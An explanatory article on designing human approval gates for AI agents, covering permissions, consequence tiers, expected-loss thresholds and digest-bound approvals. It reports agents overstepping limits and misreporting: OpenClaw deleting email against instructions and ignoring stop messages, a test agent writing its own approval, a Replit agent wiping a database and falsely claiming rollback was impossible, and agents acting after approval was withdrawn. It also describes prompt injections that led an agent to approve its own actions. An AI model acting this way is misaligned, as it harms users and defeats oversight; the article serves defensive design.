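# Human approval gates for AI agents: scope, identity and standing permissions

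## What an approval gate is and where it sits

An approval gate is a point in a software system where an AI agent's proposed action waits until an authorised person approves or refuses it. An AI agent is an AI model, today almost always a large language model, that completes tasks by using software tools such as email, a file system or a payment service. Companies put gates before actions that spend money, affect people or systems outside the user's own workspace, or have effects that are hard to undo. Offices used similar controls long before AI, such as countersigned cheques and purchase orders. Agents make this kind of control harder to run because the same request can lead a model to different actions on different occasions, and because text the model reads while it works, including text written by strangers, can redirect it.

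### An instruction is not a gate

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails anyway (her posts are reproduced in Willison, 2026). Yue sent it four messages over three minutes, first asking what it was doing and finally writing "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it to stop it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she lost hundreds of emails.

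Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). She had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it followed her instruction. Her real inbox was much bigger, and its size triggered compaction. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session nears the limit, the agent's software replaces the history with a summary. By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction.

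*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens in a reconstruction of Yue's case. It used a nearly identical user request, a test mailbox of 460 emails and an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025. Once a session passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the software compacted it, and a script then told the agent to continue, with phrases such as "Keep going" that never authorised a deletion. The researchers took 20 sessions to the point of compaction and continued each one five times. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but it made deletions in 30 of the 100 continuations.

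Most of that comes from the missing sentence. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary dropped the user's condition, and in two of the 25 where the summary kept it. But when the researchers restated the condition in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 continuations. In one, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

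Twenty underlying sessions with one older model are too few to tell us much about rates for current products, and a stronger model may well do better. The test's design is still relevant because it matches many real set-ups. A deletion ran as soon as the model requested it, and no other component checked whether the user had agreed. Wang and colleagues also built a separate program that stores the user's lasting instructions and adds them back after each compaction. It raised the share of instructions that survived from an average of 17% to over 90%, but the only safeguard is still the model's compliance with them.

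The same weakness affects the rule files that many coding agents read at the start of a session, which contain user instructions such as "never touch the production database". Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, consider such rules no better than asking the agent to promise to behave, since the model that interprets them is the one an attacker may have misled. In evaluations cited in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), a model's stated refusal also did not reliably predict whether it would take the forbidden action.

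### The path from proposal to execution

A language model relies on ordinary software around it to delete an email or move money. The model produces a tool call, a request that names a tool and supplies parameters, such as "pay this account this amount". The software receives the call and carries it out. A gate can go at the handover between the model and the software.

*Agentao* (2026), which describes a framework for running agents, sets out the check at this point as a function:

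D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, prompt or deny

The arguments are the parameters of the call, the state is the current situation of the session, and the policy is the set of rules in force. "Allow" sends the call straight to the tool, and "deny" stops it. "Prompt" is the approval gate, which holds the call until a person reviews the request and runs the tool only if that person approves it. Agentao's policy has several layers, from fixed safety checks and restrictions for a particular run down to the defaults of each tool. This order prevents a broad rule such as "allow file edits" from overriding a narrow restriction that someone set for today's task.

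An approval gate works only if the agent cannot approve its own requests. In *Agenra* (2026), a design for a language of authorisation rules, the agent may ask for execution but may not change the policy or issue approvals, and the checking component and its route to the tools need protection against tampering. In the inbox experiment, the user's consent existed only as text in a conversation to which the model was also adding text. An approval that the model made up therefore worked as well as a real one, whereas it would have had no effect with a gate in place.

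OpenClaw does have a gate for one kind of action, which its documentation page *Exec approvals* describes as a check on commands that the agent wants to run on a user's actual machine rather than in an isolated environment. The check happens on the machine that will execute the command. When a command needs a decision, the software sends a request to the owner's control panel or Mac app and runs the command only if the owner approves. If the software can't reach anyone, it normally refuses the command, which security engineers call failing closed. As of May 2026, though, the prompts were off unless the owner tightened the settings. Yue's explanation, as Willison quoted it, covered the lost instruction but not these settings.

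*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that where a check is enforced determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block. Suppose a gate covers the "send email" tool, but the agent also has a tool that runs scripts. A script can send email without passing through the gate. Checks lower down, in the operating system or around the isolated environment where tools run, catch more of these bypasses. But the requests they produce are harder for a person to judge, because a request to open a network connection gives an approver far less information than a request to send a particular letter to a particular client.

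A gate in the right place can still fail. *Agenra* acknowledges that the monitor can't apply a rule missing from its policy. The paper also notes that if a compromised address directory returns the wrong address, the monitor may follow its lookup rule correctly and still let the message go to the wrong person.

### Permission and approval

Permission determines what an agent can do at all, including which accounts it can log in to, which tools it can call and which files it can open. Approval is a decision that the agent may take a particular action now. An office worker with a company card has permission to buy things but may still need a manager's approval to buy a laptop.

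Permissions should follow least privilege, an old computer security principle that each user or program should have only the access its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives two everyday examples of breaches. One is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and the other is an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

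The guidance also describes a longer, hypothetical procurement scenario. To reduce friction, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each step. The attack does not require exotic techniques.

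An approval gate would probably have helped at the moment of payment, if it sat outside the agent's reach. Narrower permissions would have helped earlier and with less effort, because a tool without access to contracts can't alter them and nobody has to review the attempt. Permissions alone aren't enough either, because an agent that pays suppliers must be able to make payments, and the access rules may not separate the right payment from the wrong one. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) accordingly listed minimum permissions and human approval of high-impact actions as separate measures in its July 2026 advice.

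Permissions and approvals also differ in timing. Organisations usually set permissions in advance and leave them alone, while an approval applies at a particular time. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check an agent's entitlements once at start-up and then rely on the result, since an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" long after circumstances have changed.

### Maria and the supplier's invoice

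A small firm, for example, uses an agent to handle incoming invoices. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, matches each invoice with an order and prepares the payment. It proposes to pay a supplier 4,800 euros by making a tool call that contains the supplier's name, a bank account number, the amount and the invoice reference. The firm's payment software holds the call, and Maria in accounts must approve it before any money moves. The firm is the principal, meaning the party the agent acts for, and Maria is the approver.

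Maria clicks "approve". For that click to mean anything, the system has to be able to answer three questions about it.

An approval gate's protection depends on who can approve an action. If the software accepts a "yes" from anyone in the firm's chat channel, a trainee can release the payment, and so can the agent if it can post there. Existing gates vary a good deal on this. OpenClaw describes its command approvals as a guard against accidental execution and warns that they aren't an authentication boundary between individual users.

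An approval may be recorded as covering more actions than the person intended. Maria may have meant to approve only this payment, but the software may have recorded consent to all payments to this supplier, or to any use of the payment tool until further notice. Many products put an "always allow" button next to the ordinary approval button. Clicking it creates a standing permission, which approves a whole class of later actions in advance.

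An approval can cover only the tool or also the values the agent passes to it. Maria saw the amount, 4,800 euros, and ideally the account number. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows what can go wrong when an approval covers only the tool. In its example, a user named Alice approves sending a reply, and her approval permits the next use of the send tool, whatever the content. Before the reply goes out, a malicious instruction hidden in text that the agent has read triggers a different send, containing private data. The monitor allows that message and then blocks Alice's reply, because her approval was valid for only one message. If Alice instead approves the exact content, the monitor blocks the attacker's message and allows her reply. Similarly, Maria would be safer approving 4,800 euros to one account for one invoice than approving "a payment".

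### How common gates are, and what people approve

Approval at run time is now a standard feature. Wang, Li and Tian reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Devin and ChatGPT, and found it in 15. Sixteen let people limit what the agent can reach, such as particular folders, tools or network addresses, and 14 let them write policies. Most systems therefore combine some form of permission with approval.

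The figure of 15 counts every system that ships at least one such mechanism, whether or not it is turned on, so it includes OpenClaw despite its permissive default. The survey also treats the convergence of so many companies on human approval as evidence that it is more reliable than the automated alternatives. That seems too strong, because a confirmation prompt is easy to build and moves responsibility to the user, so companies would have reasons to ship one even if it worked poorly.

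In a smaller study, *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four of them relied on frequent prompts to the user at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permissions policy, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or give approval in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set a permissions policy at all.

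In most of the systems that Wang, Li and Tian surveyed, a person approves a single command or call. Claude Code, by default, prompts for each shell command, Manus for each terminal command, and ChatGPT's Actions feature for each call to an outside service. Other requests show a file change as a "diff", with the old and new lines together, as Claude Code does for edits. Devin, a coding agent, presents a plan before it starts and the finished code changes at the end. Codex and Gemini CLI also request wider permissions when the agent runs into a limit, and approval changes what the agent can do from then on.

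Each of these suits a different kind of work. Coding tools, which feature heavily in the survey, take many small steps, so a request to restructure a login module can set off dozens of prompts. That is enough to cause approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Approving a plan reduces the interruptions, but the reviewer decides before the agent has all the details. If Maria approves "pay this month's supplier invoices" on the first of the month, the agent hasn't yet read the invoice for 4,800 euros, so her approval specifies neither the amount nor the account.

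## Choosing which actions must wait for a person

Maria's invoice agent may make dozens of tool calls before it proposes a payment. It opens emails, reads attachments, looks up orders and fills in a form. If Maria had to approve every call, approval fatigue could lead her to approve the 4,800 euro payment without reading the request. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which calls need her approval.

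Meta faced the same choice with Muse, a personal agent for consumers that it launched in September 2026. Its executives also worried about reflexive approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta therefore designed Muse to ask about more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk tasks the user had already authorised, which only works if the system can tell which actions are sensitive.

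### What makes an action consequential

The basic tests for a consequential action are whether it involves money, affects outsiders or can be reversed. The sensitivity of the data and the number of items affected also help to judge how serious the action is.

Spending is the easiest to check because a payment call normally includes an amount that software can compare with a limit. But an agent can make some commitments to spend without submitting an amount, such as by agreeing to a price in a chat message or starting a free trial that later becomes a paid subscription.

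The test of whether an action affects outsiders separates a draft from a sent letter, and an entry in the user's own calendar from an invitation to a client. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) calls this dimension "externality" and includes effects on other people, money and the physical world.

Whether an action can be undone often depends on things outside the action, such as whether a backup exists. An agent can misjudge this, so a gate shouldn't rely on the agent's opinion. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform ran a destructive command on a live database, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The command erased records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then told its user that rollback was impossible,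 but the restore worked.

Data sensitivity matters even when an agent only reads. If an agent reads a bank statement, it and possibly the company that runs it get information the user may not have meant to share. Yan's categories of sensitive data are health, credentials and identity, finances, location and personal communications. Users can withdraw an agent's access later, but Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says there is "no taking back" what it has already seen, in Grantham-Philips (2026), *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*.

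A trivial action can become serious when an agent applies it to many items. Few people would want a prompt before an agent archives one newsletter, but Summer Yue would have wanted one before OpenClaw deleted hundreds of her emails. The software has to keep a running count, because an agent can delete 400 emails through 400 separate calls that each look harmless.

### One "send" tool, two very different messages

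In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, accepted an offer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, as Grantham-Philips reported. Robb was out and didn't know anyone was coming. The buyer waited outside for about 20 minutes, according to a Guardian report cited in EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

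At first nobody outside Meta could tell whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, replied that the company had investigated similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that this didn't explain Robb's case.

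Robb had entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, according to a Business Insider report cited by Arntz (2026) in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*. EconoTimes reports that he chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. Robb said he learned, after reviewing the activity with Meta, that this permission covered a reply template containing his address. Singleton said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls".

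Singleton's finding and Robb's complaint are compatible. Robb thought he had allowed Muse to answer questions about a keyboard, and he expected it to ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. But the permission was for sending Marketplace messages, so it covered both "yes, it's still available" and a message with his home address. The second message discloses where he lives and brings a stranger to his door, and he can't take it back.

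Muse does have separate checks for some steps, including sending email and making purchases, so sending the same address by email might have triggered a prompt. Such a rule is based on the channel, even though the harm depends on what the message contains and who receives it.

Robb later told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him. If Muse stores that instruction only as text for the model to read, it is no more of a gate than the instruction Yue gave OpenClaw. Robb also said Meta plans to make the Marketplace prompt clearer. That should help people understand what they are allowing, but a clearer prompt alone won't separate an address from any other reply.

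Technical tools have the same problem. The command that erased the Replit user's records was called "db:push", and nothing in that name suggests deletion. Many agents also have general tools, such as "click" or "run script", whose names reveal almost nothing about what a particular call will do.

### Tiers of consequence

One common-sense answer is to sort actions into tiers and give each tier a default control. UT Austin's slides set out five, which run from reading to permanent deletion:

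| Tier | Examples | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reading code, inspecting logs | Runs automatically, with login credentials limited in scope |
| Local and reversible | Editing a separate working copy, running tests | Runs automatically; the system shows the changes and cleans up |
| Shared and reversible | Proposing a draft code change, creating an object in a test environment | Runs and notifies people; the agent acts under a stable identity |
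| External and consequential | Sending an email, publishing a grade, releasing software | Waits for a person to approve the exact action |
| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting data, replacing a master key | Needs two people, or an emergency "break-glass" procedure |

A break-glass procedure lets someone override the normal rule in an emergency, but requires stronger identity checks, fuller logs and a review afterwards. The notification in the middle tier suits actions that colleagues can see and reverse, since they can object before lasting harm occurs.

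In Maria's firm, the agent could read orders and match invoices to them without asking. It could place a draft payment in a shared queue and notify her. Making the payment would require her approval, and deleting the supplier records would require a second person's approval as well.

The slides rightly base the boundary on an action's impact, but the examples in the table are still kinds of action. Taken literally, the lowest tier would let an agent read Maria's private messages or the firm's payroll without asking. A designer can fix this by moving any call that involves sensitive data up a tier or two.

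Robb has the opposite problem. Every Marketplace reply goes to an outsider, so a strict reading would make him approve "yes, it's still available" each time, and he would have little reason to use the agent. A more useful rule would let routine answers through and hold any message that contains an address, a price below his minimum or a time to meet. The gate has to inspect the values in each call to apply this rule.

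### Magentic-UI's two stages

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, is an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). It combines fixed labels with a check on the particular action. Every action goes through a component called the action guard before it runs.

In the first stage, the guard checks a label that the developer has attached to each type of action. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the guard requires the user's approval. Scrolling a page is "never irreversible", so it runs. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", because the button could open the next page of results or place an order. The guard passes these "maybe" actions to the second stage, a separate language model with its own instructions, which judges whether the action needs a person's approval.

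This division is sensible. The fixed labels are quick and consistent, and no text on a web page can change them. The model handles cases where the type of action isn't enough to decide whether a person must approve it. But many important actions on the web, including purchases, bookings and form submissions, are clicks, so much of the protection depends on the model's judgement.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Participants wanted a guard on payments, and some also mentioned sending emails and subscribing to services. Half thought a prompt before adding something to a shopping cart was unnecessary because they saw little risk in it. Two preferred more prompts than necessary so that they wouldn't miss anything important. The study is too small and its tasks too narrow to settle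 which actions should require approval, but the split suggests that users should be able to adjust this themselves.

The researchers also ran 24 attack scenarios, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded against the default configuration. That configuration also ran the agent in isolated containers and gave it a fresh browser without the user's logins, so the result doesn't show how many dangerous clicks the judge would miss on its own. When the researchers turned off the protections in a development version, hidden instructions led the agent to log in to its own web interface and approve its own actions.

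Reversibility is also only one of the tests. Scrolling through someone's medical records changes nothing on the page, so a guard with these labels would count it as reversible and let it run.

### Sorting tools by their descriptions

Magentic-UI's developers could label its actions by hand because they built most of them. Many agents now pick up tools while they work from outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. No central body checks that a tool's name and description match what it does. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and these tools and uses the language model Claude Sonnet 5 to sort the tools by consequence.

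The model reads a tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs, then labels the type of action (such as read, delete, send or spend), the sensitivity of the data and whether the effects reach beyond the user. A tool can have several action labels. The program stores the labels and applies the user's rules whenever the agent calls the tool. A rule can allow a category, ask the user about it or forbid it. If several rules apply, the program follows the strictest.

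To test the sorting, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and chose 120 of them for three people to label independently. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the selection was harder than a random sample. Yan used 20 of the 120 to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 for the test.

On those 100 unseen tools, the model agreed with the human labels on the main action 90% of the time, but it matched the full set of action labels for only 69% of the tools. It agreed about 87% of the time on whether a tool affects outsiders and 78% on data sensitivity. The 78% is a weak result for the test that would flag a home address or a bank record.

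Yan also compared the model with simpler methods on all 120 tools, which slightly favored the model because they included the 20 used for refinement. Searching the name or description for words such as "delete" identified the right main action for 78% of tools, compared with 90% for the model. On the full set of labels, the keyword method scored 43% and the model 72.5%. Names and descriptions therefore contain some information, but a tool often has a second effect that no single verb indicates.

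Errors matter most when a user has forbidden something. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category of action, and the classifier failed to block 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools outside it. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The test used only ordinary tool descriptions, so an attacker who wrote a misleading one could presumably get past the classifier more often.

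A stronger model would probably reduce these errors, but it wouldn't have helped Robb. The program classifies each tool once, by what the tool can do, and doesn't look at the contents of individual calls. A Marketplace messaging tool would be labeled "send" for every message, whether or not the message contained an address. Sorting by tool is useful for finding the calls that deserve a closer look, but something else has to check their contents.

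### When a prompt is worth its cost

Tiers and labels rank actions but don't say where to draw the line. A simple calculation of expected loss can help. It uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that the action is unwanted
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is
- L is the loss if an unwanted action goes through
- c is the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and any delay

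If the action runs without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With a prompt, the firm pays c and still suffers the loss in the cases the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The second figure is lower, and asking is worthwhile, when:

p × d × L > c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one payment in 1,000 is wrong (p = 0.001), the reviewer catches 90% of wrong payments (d = 0.9), a wrong payment loses 10,000 euros (L = 10,000) and each prompt costs 1 euro. A prompt then prevents an expected loss of p × d × L = 0.001 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 9 euros. That is more than the prompt costs, so the system should ask. The expected cost per payment is 10 euros without a prompt and 2 euros with one, including the prompt itself.

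On the same assumptions, the break-even loss is about 1,100 euros. Maria's 4,800-euro invoice would justify a prompt, because asking would avoid an expected loss of 4.32 euros, but a 50-euro order for printer paper would not. A firm could use a figure like this as its first threshold for payments.

Most of the earlier tests affect L in the formula. A backup lowers L to the cost of restoring the data. The number of items multiplies L. If losing an email costs 5 euros on average, deleting one doesn't justify a prompt, but deleting 460 in a batch does, because it puts 2,300 euros at risk. The running count matters because a system that assessed each deletion separately would never prompt for approval.

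The formula is much less precise than it looks. Nobody has a good figure for the loss when a stranger turns up at someone's home, and p can jump when an attacker plants instructions in an email the agent reads, which an average over ordinary days would miss. A firm may also reasonably refuse to risk a loss that would bankrupt it, even when the expected loss is small. For such actions, always requiring a person's approval is safer than relying on an estimate.

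The catch rate d is also easy to overestimate. In Yan's user study, people who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. At that rate, the prompt in the example still saves 6 euros for each euro spent, and would pay for itself even if the reviewer caught only slightly more than one wrong payment in ten.

But d depends on how often the system prompts the reviewer. Suppose a firm adds prompts for dozens of trivial actions, and this lowers the reviewer's catch rate on large payments from 90% to 60%. The expected loss on each 10,000-euro payment then rises by 3 euros. The cost of a trivial prompt, c, should therefore include this added loss as well as the few seconds of Maria's time.

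### What to do with uncertain cases

Sometimes the software can't determine whether a call is consequential. In the payment example, an unnecessary prompt wastes 1 euro, while failing to ask about a payment gives up 9 euros of expected protection. The system should therefore ask whenever the chance that the call is consequential exceeds one in nine, or about 11%. If it asks only when a call is probably consequential, it will ask too rarely.

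Yan's program sends a call to the user if the classifier's confidence in its label is below 0.6, or if the classifier fails or returns an invalid answer. In the simulation, this rule cut the share of forbidden tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. Confidence fell below 0.6 for only three of the 120 tools, so most of the errors came from cases where the classifier was confident in a wrong label.

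Those percentages can add up to many prompts, because harmless calls usually outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 harmless calls and 10 dangerous ones in a day, and the error rates for tools also hold for calls. Unnecessary prompts would rise from 40 to 70 a day, and in return a person would see, on average, about one more dangerous call every three days. With the invented figures above, the 30 extra prompts would cost 30 euros and provide less than 3 euros of protection. If each dangerous call put a million euros at risk, the protection would be worth far more than the prompts cost.

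Asking a person about each tool once takes less effort than asking every time the agent calls it. Yan's program labels a tool on discovery and then reuses the label, so an administrator could settle the doubtful labels during set-up. That would also remove some inconsistency. When Yan had the classifier label ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, and not all of those five had confidence scores below the threshold. Disagreement between runs could therefore serve as a second sign that a person should decide.

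An administrator can't decide in advance whether a message reveals too much. For Robb's listing, ordinary software could have checked each outgoing reply for his stored address and held any that contained it. A model would still have to spot less obvious disclosures, such as "the blue door opposite the station", and a person would have to decide whether to send them. If that person doesn't answer, the gate should fail closed, as UT Austin's slides advise, and leave the message unsent.

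## Tying an approval to one exact action

Maria has read the request to pay 4,800 euros and clicked "approve". The payment may go out later, and another part of the system may send it. In the meantime, the agent can revise the call, the supplier's details can change and the firm can tighten its rules. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which sets out conditions for running high-risk AI actions, adds that an approval may cover an earlier version of the action instead of the final one. Binding makes Maria's approval valid only for the payment she approved. Binding is mostly ordinary record-keeping, with one piece of cryptography.

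### From the proposal to the payment

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for business systems in which the software saves a snapshot of the proposed call, including the tool, the parameters and the records they refer to. The software then suspends that piece of work and asks the approver for a decision, while the agent can do other tasks. If the approver agrees, the software resumes from the snapshot rather than asking the model to produce the call again, because the second call might differ from the first.

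Next, the software writes the action in a standard form. One system might record the amount as "4800" and another as "4,800.00", or put the account before the payee. A program that compared the two texts would treat them as different payments. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built an approval system called Agent Step-Up that uses RFC 8785, a published standard for writing the same data in the same way every time. Maria's payment might look like this:

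`{"account":"NL00EXMP0000003301","amount":"4800.00","currency":"EUR","invoice":"2026-117","tool":"pay_supplier"}`

The standard fixes the layout but doesn't establish whether two differently written values mean the same thing. Agent Step-Up therefore converts values to a consistent form first, for example by putting email addresses in lower case and expanding shortened file paths. It also refuses any call with a parameter that the tool's definition doesn't list. Designers have to make sure the conversion keeps every detail that matters, or two different actions will look identical.

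The software then computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the standard form. Agent Step-Up uses a common method called SHA-256:

h = SHA-256(standard form of the action)

The same action always gives the same digest, h, and changing even one character gives a different one. The researchers assume that nobody can find two different actions with the same digest.

Maria sees the payment as it appears in the frozen copy, not as the agent describes it. The screen and the later check must calculate the digest the same way. *ADR-132* is a design record for an open-source extension that runs AI agents in the TYPO3 website software. It reports that one of the extension's two approval screens returned no digest, so a person using it could approve a step that the screen had never displayed. The developers moved the calculation into one small component that both the display and the check now use.

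When Maria approves, the software records her decision with the digest, an expiry time and a nonce, a number the system uses only once. The expiry time limits how long the approval is valid. The nonce distinguishes this approval from every other one. Without it, this month's and next month's rent payments could have the same digest if the amount, account and reference were the same, and one approval might be used for both.

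Just before the payment, the software checks that the approval is still valid and that the relevant facts haven't changed. It then claims the approval by marking it as used, and executes the stored copy. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), the gate likewise records the permission as used in a ledger before the action runs. Checking and claiming the approval must happen as one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of a request arrived together, both could pass the check before either claimed the approval. The TYPO3 developers also got this wrong, because one of their checks ran before the software claimed the approval, when the record could still change.

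Suppose that a malicious email now misleads the agent, and it returns with Maria's approval number and a request for 48,000 euros. The software puts the new request into standard form and computes its digest. The extra zero changes the digest, so the software refuses the payment. Other cases work in a similar way:

| Request after Maria's approval | Result |
|---|---|
| The approval number alone | The stored payment of 4,800 euros runs once |
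| 48,000 euros to the same account | Refused, because the digest differs |
| 4,800 euros, with one digit of the account changed | Refused, because the digest differs |
| The original payment again the next day | Refused, because the approval is used |
| The original payment after the expiry time | Refused, and Maria has to decide again |

Comparing digests becomes important when a different machine carries out the action, instead of the software executing its own stored copy. Agent Step-Up can then issue a short-lived token that contains the digest, and the receiving service checks the token before it acts. An auditor can also compare the digest with the payment later. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's draft proposal for an internet standard, describes a portable receipt for a named person's approval of one exact action.

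Kodathala and colleagues tested Agent Step-Up in 27,108 scripted trials. It stopped every attempt to substitute a different action or reuse an approval, while a version without binding allowed them all. They also used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that an action runs only if the approver's device has signed that action's digest, and that each approval allows at most one execution. When they removed the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use guarantee failed.

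These results are reassuring about the design but not surprising, since comparing two digests should give the right answer every time. The trials used simulated approvers, so they didn't test whether Maria would notice a wrong account number before she clicked.

### Payment law did this first

European payment rules contain a version of this idea, called dynamic linking. A customer who pays online may have to confirm the payment with an authentication code. According to Kodathala and colleagues, technical standards that the European Commission issued in 2018 require that the customer see the amount and the payee, and that the code be tied to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. A fraudster who tricks someone into confirming a 20-euro purchase therefore can't use that code to send 2,000 euros to another account.

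Dynamic linking would catch both changes in Maria's case, the extra zero and the altered account. It works well for payments because most of the harm from a wrong payment depends on the amount and the recipient.

Many agent actions have no such short list of important values. An email could cause damage through its recipients, blind copies, text or attachments. The effect of a deletion depends on which records it selects. A digest of the whole call extends the payment rule to every value, so the designer doesn't have to guess which ones matter. The drawback is that harmless changes also invalidate the approval, so Maria has to approve again if the agent corrects a typo in the payment reference.

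### Microsoft's ADR 0030 and current practice

Microsoft has a similar design in its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which the company describes as adding policy enforcement, identity checks and isolation to running agents (Microsoft, 2026). Kodathala and colleagues say the design, set out in architecture decision record (ADR) 0030, ties a fresh approval to a digest of the operation's standard form. They name it as one of the two designs closest to their own, Agent Step-Up, and say that none of the cryptography in Agent Step-Up is new.

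Developers who want to bind an approval to one exact action therefore have examples to copy, but many common tools don't provide this binding by default. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks for building agents and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three provided it, one did so partly and four didn't. OpenAI's Agents SDK, one of the three, links each call to one set of values in standard form and rejects a resumed run if the values differ. The audit covers the frameworks as supplied, and a careful developer could close several of the gaps.

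The problem also occurs outside frameworks, in released agent products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about products that executed something other than what a person had approved. The flaws have all since been fixed.

### When the facts change while the approver decides

Suppose the request reaches Maria at nine. At ten, a colleague pays the same invoice by hand. At eleven, the supplier phones another colleague to say that someone has broken into its email and sent out invoices with a false account number. Maria approves the request at noon. The agent's payment call hasn't changed, so the digest matches and the software would send the money.

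*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent. The call stays the same, but a change elsewhere alters its effect. An email to "project team" reaches more people after someone joins the team. An instruction to delete all unpaid orders removes different records on Friday than it would have on Monday. The paper proposes EffectGuard, a program that rehearses a risky action first so that the person can approve its effect. For a deletion, the rehearsal could list the records that would disappear.

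A rehearsal can also go out of date, so the approval should include the facts it depends on. UT Austin's lecture slides give the example of an agent that publishes a make-up quiz for one student. The request contains the opening and closing times, a digest of the questions and two preconditions: nobody has attempted the quiz, and it isn't already published. Maria's payment could also have preconditions, that the invoice is still unpaid and that the supplier's account in the firm's records matches the one on the request.

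Santos-Grueiro turns this into a general rule called commit-time authorization. At the moment when an action takes effect, the system must find at least one justification that meets all these conditions:

valid = live approval + current facts + completed earlier steps + exact match + permitted route

A "live" approval is one that nobody has withdrawn, and an "exact match" means the approval covers this particular action. A permitted route cannot include a branch of the work that someone has since cancelled.

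A single approval has to meet all the conditions. Suppose Maria approves the payment when the supplier's record is at version 7. Someone then updates the record to version 8, and a colleague approves the payment again but withdraws that approval an hour later. A careless program could check separately whether any approval is still live and whether anyone approved the payment under version 8. Maria's approval would pass the first check and her colleague's would pass the second, although no live approval covers the payment under the current record.

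Santos-Grueiro tested telling the agent to check for changes itself, using five models on 18 tasks that involved writing to business services. The instructions allowed a write only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. In 36 runs per model, the owner of the service withdrew the approval or changed a relevant fact partway through.

When nobody told the agent about the change, GPT-5.6 Sol still completed the unauthorised action in 25 of its 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. The models weren't entirely at fault, because they couldn't have detected some of the changes with their tools. But with the 14 changes they could have detected, GPT still went ahead in eight cases and Sonnet in nine.

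A timely notice nearly eliminated unauthorised completions for these two models, with one for GPT and none for Sonnet. A tool for checking the current status had mixed results. GPT used it after the change in 34 of the 36 runs and went ahead in only two, while Sonnet used it in 12 and went ahead in 22. A firm could perhaps rely on a good model to respond to a warning, but not to check for changes without one.

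When the service itself checked the authority as it wrote the change, no unauthorised action went through. The test guaranteed that outcome, since the service and the scoring used the same rule. A second test on coding tasks is more useful because it shows what happens after a refusal. Three of the models tried to publish software after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. They published it in all 12 runs without the check and in none with it. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agent published to a separate staging area, for which it had permission. The instructions had named this alternative, so agents may cope less well when they have to find one.

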